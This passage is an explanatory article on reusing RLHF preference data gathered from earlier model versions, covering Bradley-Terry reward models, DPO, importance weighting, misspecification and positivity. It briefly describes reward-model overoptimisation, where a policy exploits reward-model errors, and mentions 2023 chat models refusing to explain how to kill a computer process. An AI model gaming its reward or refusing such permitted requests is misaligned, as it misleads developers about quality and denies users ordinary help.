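# Reusing preference data gathered from earlier models in continual alignment

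## Preference data across model versions and the options for old records

Preference data are records of people's judgements about which of two language model responses is better. Developers use them to make a model's answers more useful and agreeable to readers, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as the main way of teaching style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers make up most of the rest of post-training.

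Developers usually collect preference data more than once. They train a model on one batch of judgements, release it, and ask people to judge the new model's responses. After several rounds, most of the stored judgements concern models that have since been replaced. Lambert estimates that a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so developers have good reason to keep using the old records. But those records describe a different model's output, which is a reason to doubt whether they should be reused.

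### The training loop

A round starts with a language model, called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the judgement make up one comparison. The developer can train a reward model on the comparisons to score any response, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Alternatively, the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods produce a new policy, which the developer samples from in the next round.

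This loop dates back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model and the first big success of RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that developers can repeat the comparison and optimisation steps indefinitely, each time collecting judgements on the best policy so far. Most of their own comparisons, though, came from policies trained only on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which the preference data, prompts, safety policies and reward models all change. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe going through 15 model versions this way at Meta.

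Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop as an algorithm. In each round, the previous round's policy generates the new pairs, so the developer accumulates one dataset per round and has to form a single training set from them. Wolf et al. consider three ways to do this: using only the newest dataset, joining all of them, or sampling from each so that the total size stays the same.

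Data can also age within a single round. Lambert describes a typical data vendor contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and expects teams to discard more of the early batches because their quality is poor. Poor quality is a separate problem from age, but the two are hard to tell apart in a log sorted by date.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

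$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference in scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the observed judgements as probable as possible. For a comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

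$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

It is close to zero when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and it grows as the model gets the order more badly wrong.

The policy then learns to earn a high score without straying far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. It maximises

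$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate. Where the reward model is accurate depends on which comparisons it was trained on, so the age of the data already matters here.

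The same authors showed that this objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ expresses the score through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

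Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $h(y)$ measures how much more probable $\pi_\theta$ makes a response $y$ than the reference policy does. The loss falls as $h$ rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get the most weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues call this a per-example importance weight, but it does not depend on the age of a record or the model that produced it.

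An old comparison can help train a reward model, which then scores new responses from the current policy. DPO instead changes the probabilities of the stored responses themselves. If the current policy would hardly ever write either response, the update mostly affects text that users never see. Lambert lists this reliance on other models' responses among the proposed reasons why DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He also reports that developers differ on whether to include responses from the model in training. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 found that some responses should come from that model. The developers of the later Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen response from one outside model and every rejected response from a much weaker one, on the theory that the contrast between responses matters more than their source.

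### Overoptimisation and gold reward models

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Overoptimisation begins when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and its judgements counted as the truth. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels, and the policy was then optimised against the proxies.

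When the policy generated $n$ responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above.) The gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With reinforcement learning, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which has a similar shape.

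In these experiments the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner, but its gold score was no better at any given distance from the starting policy. Lambert, by contrast, states as a general rule that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on training settings.

Proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more. Using four times as much data made a substantial difference, but training on the same data four times made none. On this evidence, a developer who discards old records cannot make up for the loss by repeating the new ones.

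How large the loss is depends on how much data remains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend. The formula combines two ceilings. A policy that must stay near its reference cannot concentrate on the best responses, which gives the $K$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, while the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve beats the average by only about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, which gives the logarithm. If the data are the tighter limit, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 3%. Discarding half of a very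 large log may therefore be cheap. But all the comparisons in this experiment came from one fixed policy, so the law treats every record as equally relevant, and that is exactly what is in doubt for old ones.

### What a log should store

Each comparison in Wolf and colleagues' algorithm consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. That is enough to train on today, but deciding what to do with the record two years later requires more information.

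| Field | Later use |
|---|---|
| Prompt, including system prompt and earlier turns | Compare old prompts with what users ask now |
| Both responses | Judge the pair again, or compute its probability under the current model |
| Label, with ties and strength of preference | Tell close calls from clear ones |
| Model version, for each response | Drop or keep records by model, and load the right reference policy |
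| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Reconstruct the distribution that produced the response |
| Probability of each response when sampled | Compute importance weights without the old model |
| Annotator | Tell a change of staff from a change of taste |
| Guideline version | Find judgements made under withdrawn rules |
| Date | Look for gradual drift that no version number marks |

Response probabilities are the easiest field to neglect and among the hardest to recover. The sampling software has them when it generates a response, but recovering them later requires running the old model again under the old settings, which is impossible once the developer has deleted the model. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a substitute reference model on the preferred responses when the generating model is unavailable. This reduces the mismatch with the original model, but a model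 fitted only to preferred responses does not recover the distribution that produced both the preferred and the rejected ones.

One version number per batch is too coarse to describe how the preference pairs were produced. Nie and colleagues drew alternative responses from a pool of policies, used a prompted model to rewrite others, and filtered out pairs with large differences in length or emoji count. Each step changes which pairs reach the annotators, so the log should also include the selection rules.

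### Three ways a record goes out of date

The probability of a record splits into three factors, and each can change independently:

$$P(x)\;\times\;P(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

An older model's responses differ from the current model's. Suppose the old model often made arithmetic mistakes and the current one rarely does. The old preference data then contains many comparisons of a wrong answer with a right one, but few that help to choose between two right answers, which is the choice the current model's responses usually require.

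Prompts change between model versions. People who once asked a chatbot for birthday poems may now ask it to fix software. The old comparisons of poems are still correct, but they cover a smaller share of what users ask for.

The right label for an old preference pair can change even though the texts stay the same. Chat models released in 2023 sometimes refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and Lambert reports that the industry has since settled on a narrower set of harms. An annotator who rewarded such a refusal under cautious guidelines might well mark it down today.

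A change in the responses or prompts is covariate shift. The old label is still correct for its own pair, and harm arises mainly when the reward model is too simple to score both old and new responses correctly. A change in judgement is preference drift, which makes the old label wrong for current use. Comparing the probabilities of old and new responses cannot detect preference drift, because those probabilities do not depend on the judgement.

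### Propensity scores and weights

Inverse probability weighting is a long-standing method in medicine for correcting data collected under the wrong probabilities. It relies on the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives a treatment, given that person's characteristics. Chesnaye, Stel and colleagues, in *An introduction to inverse probability of treatment weighting in observational research*, illustrate the method with two forms of dialysis, extended-hours and conventional. A patient with diabetes has a 25% chance of receiving extended-hours dialysis, and a patient without diabetes has a 75% chance. Diabetics make up a quarter of the extended group and three quarters of the conventional group, so a raw comparison of survival would partly measure the effect of diabetes. The method weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient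 received. A diabetic on extended dialysis counts as 1/0.25 = 4 people, and a diabetic on conventional dialysis counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33. After weighting, half of each group has diabetes. The method is less reliable when a patient received a very unlikely treatment, because a probability of 1% gives a weight of 100 and that one person can dominate the result.

For comparisons, the old model's probability of producing a pair of responses replaces the propensity score. The importance weight is the pair's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability at collection, and the developer multiplies the record's loss by that weight. Medical researchers have to estimate propensities from patient characteristics, but the exact probability of a language model's response is available if somebody logged it. Weighting can't correct for responses that the old model had no chance of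 producing.

### Five options on one small log

Suppose the current model is version 3 (v3), the log holds six comparisons, and prompts and judgements have not changed. Each probability below is for the whole pair of responses given its prompt. These values are invented, and real ones would be far smaller. The last five columns show how much each record counts in training.

| Record | Model | Probability at collection | Probability under v3 | Keep all | Discard v1 | Trim above 5 | Truncate at 2 | Reweight |
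|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | v1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | v1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | v2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | v2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | v3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | | | | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Keeping all records gives each one equal weight. Discarding drops whole batches because of their age, in this case everything from v1. Reweighting applies the full importance weight to each record. Trimming removes individual records with extreme weights, while truncation keeps them but caps their weights. Wolf and colleagues' fixed-size sample is similar to discarding but milder, since it removes some of every round's data without looking at individual records.

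The bottom row is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision, computed as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Full reweighting aims at the right distribution, but record 3 carries two thirds of the total weight, so the precision is equivalent to little more than two equally weighted records. Keeping all records gives the highest number but aims at the wrong distribution, because record 1, a pair that v3 hardly ever produces, counts as much as any other.

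Record 3 is hard to handle because it came from the oldest model but shows a kind of pair that v3 produces eight times as often as v1 did. Discarding old records removes it, and so does trimming, because its relevance to v3 gives it too large a weight. Truncation keeps it at a quarter of its proper weight, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more precise.

The literature uses "trimming" and "truncation" inconsistently. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* and *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* use "trimming" for removing people, as in the table. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, use it for lowering large weights to a cut-off, which they say is also called "truncation". *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* also "trims" the largest 1% of weights by setting them to the 99th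 percentile, and Chesnaye and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* trims patients and "censors" extreme weights. Trimming this log at 5 would therefore delete record 3 in some papers' usage and leave it as the most heavily weighted record in others'.

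## Statistical theory of bias from old comparisons

Weighting makes an old log resemble the current model's output, but it also reduces the effective number of records. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that the value of this trade depends on whether the model being fitted can represent the truth. In large samples, unweighted fitting is best if it can, and importance weights are best if it cannot. With a moderate number of records, the best weights lie between these extremes, and Shimodaira chose them by estimating the expected loss.

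A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces all the probabilities with which judges prefer one response to another, and misspecified if no setting does. The result assumes pure covariate shift, meaning that judges would still give the same verdict on every old pair.

### A reward model that can represent the preferences

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that the unweighted fit is safe when the model is correct. Suppose the parameters $\theta^*$ reproduce the true preference probabilities. On any single pair, the average loss of another setting $\theta$ exceeds the loss of $\theta^*$ by the KL divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities:

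$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_\theta - L_{\theta^*} \mid x,y_1,y_2\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta\big) \ge 0.$$

Since $\theta^*$ is at least as good as any other parameter value on each pair, it is also at least as good on any mixture of pairs, whichever models generated them. A large enough log of old comparisons therefore leads to the same reward model as a large log of new ones, provided the old pairs are varied enough to determine all the parameters. Old comparisons cause no asymptotic bias, which is error that remains no matter how many records there are.

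Weights only add noise in this case. Suppose a log holds 10,000 comparisons between responses whose lengths, in hundreds of words, run from 1 to 5, and the two responses in each pair differ in length by 1. The old model wrote briefly, so 9,800 comparisons fall in the range 1 to 3 and only 200 in the range 3 to 5. The current model writes longer responses, and 90% of its pairs fall in the upper range. Assume for now that the true reward equals the length. The longer response then wins 73% of the time in both ranges, and a reward model that is linear in length has only one parameter to fit, a slope whose true value is +1.

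An unweighted fit estimates the slope with a standard error of 0.02. Matching the current model's output requires weighting the upper-range records by 0.90/0.02 = 45 and the lower-range records by 0.10/0.98 = 0.102. The weighted estimate also centres on +1, but its standard error is 0.14, more than six times as large.

Shimodaira proved that the unweighted fit was best among weighted fits, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to every possible method. Under standard regularity conditions and with enough records, no method can have a better worst-case error than the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. That error is proportional to

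$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

$\mathcal{I}_S$ is the Fisher information of the collected data, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter matters on the target distribution, and $n$ is the number of records. The error on the target distribution is large when the current model's responses depend on parameters that the old data contain little information about. Old comparisons can therefore be less useful than new ones even when they are unbiased.

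In a linear regression example from Ge and colleagues with 100 input features, shifting the average of every feature by one standard deviation doubles the error, which twice as many records would offset. Importance weights for the same shift would have an average square of $e^{100}$, and no dataset could be large enough to use them. Unlike the theorem for weighted fitting, the theorem for unweighted fitting does not require the weights to have an upper limit.

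These results cover models with a fixed number of parameters. For kernel methods, which are more flexible, Ge and colleagues cite work by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright in which unweighted fitting can be suboptimal even when the model class contains the truth. In that setting, fitting with truncated weights is optimal as long as the average squared weight is finite. Having a correct model is therefore a strong reason not to use weights, but not a conclusive one for every kind of model.

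### A reward model that cannot represent them

Now suppose judges like medium-length responses best, and the true rewards for lengths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The longer response still wins 73% of lower-range comparisons but only 27% of upper-range ones. A reward model with a single slope cannot fit both, so its fitted slope depends on how many comparisons of each kind are in the training data.

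Across the whole log, the longer response wins 0.98 × 73.1% + 0.02 × 26.9% = 72.2% of the time, and the slope that matches this rate is $\ln(0.722/0.278) = +0.95$. Among pairs from the current model, the longer response wins 0.10 × 73.1% + 0.90 × 26.9% = 31.5% of the time, and the matching slope is −0.78. The unweighted reward model therefore favours length, although the shorter response is more likely to win in nine in ten of the current model's pairs. Collecting a million more comparisons in the old proportions would only bring the estimate closer to +0.95.

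Ge and colleagues prove that there are cases where no slope is correct everywhere and the unweighted fit fails to converge to the best available parameters for the target distribution, while the weighted fit does.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same reasoning to explain overoptimisation. A developer trains the reward model on responses from the starting policy, and each step of reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from those responses. If the reward model is misspecified, its best fit for the starting policy is no longer its best fit for the current one, so the policy learns from inaccurate scores even with unlimited comparisons. By this argument, a comparison becomes old once the policy has moved far enough, however recently it was collected.

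Overoptimisation can also occur when the reward model is correctly specified, because a model trained on few comparisons makes errors that a policy can exploit. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons improved their proxies of every size.

### The weight of a pair

Ackermann and colleagues derive the importance weight of a comparison by writing out its probability under each model. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the old model and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the current one, the weight is

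$$w = \frac{P(x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)\;P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)}{P(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)\;P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The label term $P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)$ cancels because judges treat the pair the same way regardless of which model wrote it. The developer can therefore compute the weight without new judgements or knowledge of anyone's preferences. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weight would be the same if the judge had preferred the other response.

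The prompt term cancels only if users send the same prompts as often as before. Otherwise, the weight must also be multiplied by the prompt's new frequency divided by its old one. If judgements have changed, the label term does not cancel. The formula also assumes that the old model wrote both responses independently. If two different models wrote them, each ratio needs the probability from the model that wrote that response. If the developer filtered the pairs before showing them to judges, as Nie and colleagues did, the product of the two probabilities no longer equals the probability that the pair was collected.

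Since $w$ is a product, a modest change in the model can produce a large weight. If the model becomes ten times as likely to write each of two responses, their comparison gets a weight of 100.

### Treatments of the length log

The next table applies several treatments to the length log, in which the true rewards are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 and the reward model has one slope. The weights depend only on the range, which assumes that the mix of pairs within each range has not changed. The square-root row uses flattening, a compromise that Ackermann and colleagues take from Shimodaira, in which the developer raises every weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). The last column gives the average loss on the current model's pairs, ignoring sampling error. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

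| Treatment | Slope | Standard error | Effective sample size | Loss on current pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, unweighted | +0.95 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.98 |
| Square root of the weights | +0.37 | 0.04 | 2,000 | 0.78 |
| Truncate weights at 10 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 448 | 0.65 |
| Full weights, 45 and 0.102 | −0.78 | 0.13 | 247 | 0.62 |
| Trim the records with weight 45 | +1.00 | 0.02 | 9,800 | 1.00 |
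| Keep only upper-range records | −1.00 | 0.16 | 200 | 0.63 |

Trimming gives the worst reward model in the table. It removes the 200 comparisons in the upper range, where 90% of the current model's pairs fall, and leaves 9,800 comparisons, mostly of pairs the current model no longer writes. Records get large weights when they are common in the current model's output but rare in the log, so trimming large weights removes the records most like its outputs. The remaining log still gives an effective sample size of 9,800 and a small standard error, but neither measures bias.

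Truncation at 10 keeps the upper-range records but counts each at less than a quarter of its full weight. The slope has the right sign, and the loss is only slightly above the minimum. Taking the square root of the weights corrects too little for this log. The slope stays positive, and the reward model does worse than one that scores every response the same. The slope turns negative only when the weights are raised to a power above about 0.64. A developer who flattens weights to reduce noise can therefore remove most of the correction.

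Keeping only the 200 upper-range comparisons does almost as well as full weighting, although it discards 98% of the log. Discarding everything but the newest batch would work well here if that batch consisted of those 200 comparisons, but poorly if they were in older batches, because the relevant property is similarity to current output rather than date.

A more flexible reward model, with a separate reward for each length instead of a slope, makes the weights unnecessary. It estimates the step between two adjacent lengths only from comparisons of those two lengths. In the limit it recovers the rewards 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, up to an added constant, and its loss on current pairs is 0.58, the lowest possible. Weighting would not change the estimates, because all comparisons used for a given step have the same weight. But the two upper steps have only about 100 comparisons each, so their standard errors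 are about 0.23, against 0.03 for the lower steps. Only new comparisons in the upper range can reduce the larger errors.

Weighting is also limited when the reward model is simple, because the weighted fit describes preferences only near the current policy's output. A slope of −0.78 pushes the policy towards shorter responses, which is correct while most of its responses are longer than 3. If the developer keeps optimising against that slope, the policy will pass the best length and end up at length 1, where the true reward is 0. The positive slope leads to length 5, where the true reward is also 0. The developer therefore has to compute new weights and refit as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues do this at intervals, although in principle they would refit after every policy update.

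### The error bound for a weighted fit

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a weighted reward model can fall short. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $W$ the largest possible weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) \;+\; W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

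Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the current model's pairs, $\tilde\theta$ is the weighted fit, and $\theta^*$ now stands for the reward model's best possible parameters, even if not exactly right, for those pairs. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well reward models of this type can fit random labels on $n$ records. For ordinary models with bounded parameters, it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and so does the whole right-hand side.

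The factor $W$ appears because replacing one record can change the average weighted loss by as much as $WC/n$, compared with $C/n$ in an unweighted fit. Without shift, the same proof gives the bound with $W = 1$. The second term depends on $W/\sqrt{n}$, so a log whose largest weight is 45 needs about 2,000 times as many records to make that term as small as it is without shift.

The bound shows the direction of the effect better than its size. If the slope in the length log must lie between −2 and 2, the loss on one comparison never exceeds 2.13. With 10,000 records and $\delta = 5\%$, the second term alone is 2.6, which is already above that maximum. The standard error of 0.13 implies an excess loss of about 0.002. The bound is so loose because it uses only the largest weight and ignores how many records have it, so $W$ would be the same whether one record or 200 had a weight of 45.

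The bound also does not determine whether weighting is better than not weighting. The unweighted fit has less noise, but under misspecification its excess loss can stay above zero however large the log becomes. In the length log that permanent excess is 0.36, far more than the 0.002 from noise. Truncating the weights at 10 would lower $W$, but the truncated fit would no longer target the current distribution, and the theorem does not account for the resulting bias.

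### When the policy is its own reward model

The problem is sharper when a model is trained directly on comparisons, because DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation assumes that the policy can take any probability distribution over responses, but real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks, from the rewards its policy can express, the one closest to the true reward, as measured by the sum of KL divergences between true and fitted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair of responses occurs in the data.

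Their example has one prompt and three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Any change in $\theta$ that makes $a_1$ more likely makes $a_2$ less likely.

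Suppose nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The judges rightly prefer $a_1$, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the best response, $a_2$, less likely. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ ends at about 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. If nearly all comparisons are instead between $a_1$ and $a_2$, $\theta$ ends at about −0.05 and the average reward rises to 2.02. The two cases differ only in how often each pair is compared. In both, every judgement is sound, the data are unlimited, and the starting policy gives each response a one-in-three chance.

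A developer who pools logs from several model versions changes those counts. If one version contributed many comparisons of mediocre responses with bad ones, DPO can move the policy away from good responses that no judge rejected. Gopalan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward in the same example, because it evaluates the policy's whole distribution over responses. This advantage depends on the reward model's accuracy, which an old log can also reduce.

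Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number, so that the policy no longer has to account for the entire reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public preference dataset and tested it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. AuxDPO improved accuracy by 32% relative to the untrained model, compared with 14% for DPO. The test supports the diagnosis of misspecification, but it did not use comparisons from earlier versions of the same model.

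### Reward models and preference models

Making a reward model more flexible cannot always fix its errors, because people disagree. Suppose half of the judges care strongly about detail and score three responses A, B and C at 0, 3 and 6, while the other half are indifferent between them. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In the pooled data, B beats A 73% of the time, C beats B 73% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. A reward model fitted only to the first two kinds of comparison scores C about 1.95 points above A and predicts that C wins 88% of the time. A model fitted only to direct comparisons between A and C gives a gap of 1.09. No single set of scores matches all three rates, so a larger neural network cannot resolve the discrepancy.

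A Bradley-Terry score summarises how a response fares against the other responses in the data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the comparisons. If the true preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, changing that policy changes the averages and therefore the scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons from an earlier model thus partly measures how well a response does against that model's responses.

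Duplicates can shift these averages too. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that when judges differ, adding near-copies of an existing response can substantially change the standard fit, although the copies carry almost no new information about preferences. An old model that often gives similar answers would fill a log with such copies. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. In a case study where language models judged answers to one prompt, added copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

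Similarity weights serve a different purpose from importance weights, and the two can conflict. If the current model very often writes a certain kind of answer, importance weighting raises the influence of old comparisons containing it, while similarity weighting lowers their influence. The developer has to decide whether the reward model should be most accurate on common responses or should treat distinct responses evenly.

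Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent 73%, 73% and 75% as three separate preference rates. With unlimited data and a perfect model, its prediction for a pair equals the true preference rate, which does not depend on the source of the responses or how often the pair appeared in the data. They conclude that a developer could keep the same preference model between rounds and add new data to it, but would have to relearn a reward model completely.

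That conclusion is too strong as a general rule for old data. A reward model is just as independent of the data source when the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the model can represent the scores. Munos and colleagues add that a preference model fitted with limited capacity or finite data may still depend on the data distribution. A preference model takes two responses at once, so its preferences need not come from a separate score for each, but this adds no information about the responses. A preference model given only the difference in length would make the same mistake on the length log as the linear reward model.

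### Whether large reward models are misspecified

Much of the case for weighting therefore depends on how closely a large neural reward model can approximate true human preferences. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct, which favours using old comparisons unweighted. Ackermann and colleagues assume instead that human preferences generally lie outside what the reward model can represent. Theory has not settled the question. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that most earlier work on highly flexible models assumed the truth lay within the model class, and that the misspecified case had not been studied systematically.

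A developer can check a log for this problem by fitting the reward model with and without weights. If the model is correct and judgements are stable, the two fits should differ only by sampling error. In the length log, the slopes differ by 1.73, about 13 times the standard error of the weighted slope. Such a gap indicates either that the model is misspecified or that judgements have changed, and judging a sample of the old pairs again would help to tell which.

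## Overlap between the responses of old and current models

Importance weights can correct an old log only if the response pairs that the current model generates had some chance of appearing in it. Epidemiologists have the same requirement when they compare treatments, which they call positivity or overlap. Every kind of patient in the target population must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the pair of responses to the treatment, and the judge's choice to the outcome.

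### Structural and practical violations

Westreich and Cole (2010) distinguished two kinds of positivity violation, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) restated the distinction formally in *Positivity*. A structural violation means that some people in the target population could not have received the treatment. For example, nobody can estimate the effect of pregnancy on heart disease for everyone living in the United States, because many of them cannot become pregnant. A practical violation means that people could have received the treatment, but few or none in the sample did.

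For treatment $a$ and patient characteristics $z$, structural positivity requires

$$P(A = a \mid Z = z) \ge \varepsilon > 0$$

for every treatment and every $z$ that occurs in the target population. The limit $\varepsilon$ matters because a tiny probability can be as useless as zero. Doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to a patient with a known allergy, and Zivich and colleagues still count such patients as a structural violation.

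More data from the same source cannot fix a structural violation, but it may fix a practical one. Researchers often cannot tell from the data which kind has occurred. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people of one type received the treatment. Going untreated may have been impossible for them, or each may have had a 1% chance of it, in which case all 15 would still be treated 86% of the time. Epidemiologists need outside knowledge to decide between these explanations, but developers of language models can look up how the old model generated its responses.

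If the violation is structural, researchers can narrow the target population, ask a different question or rely on a model to extrapolate. In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) describe such responses as trading some closeness to the original question for the ability to answer it. For practical violations, researchers can also collect a larger sample, but this works poorly for continuous characteristics and long texts, because exact values and texts rarely recur. A statistical model can fill the gaps by interpolating, but this requires assuming that its form is correct.

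Researchers often neglect the positivity assumption. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned it and only 20 checked for violations.

### Responses that an old log cannot contain

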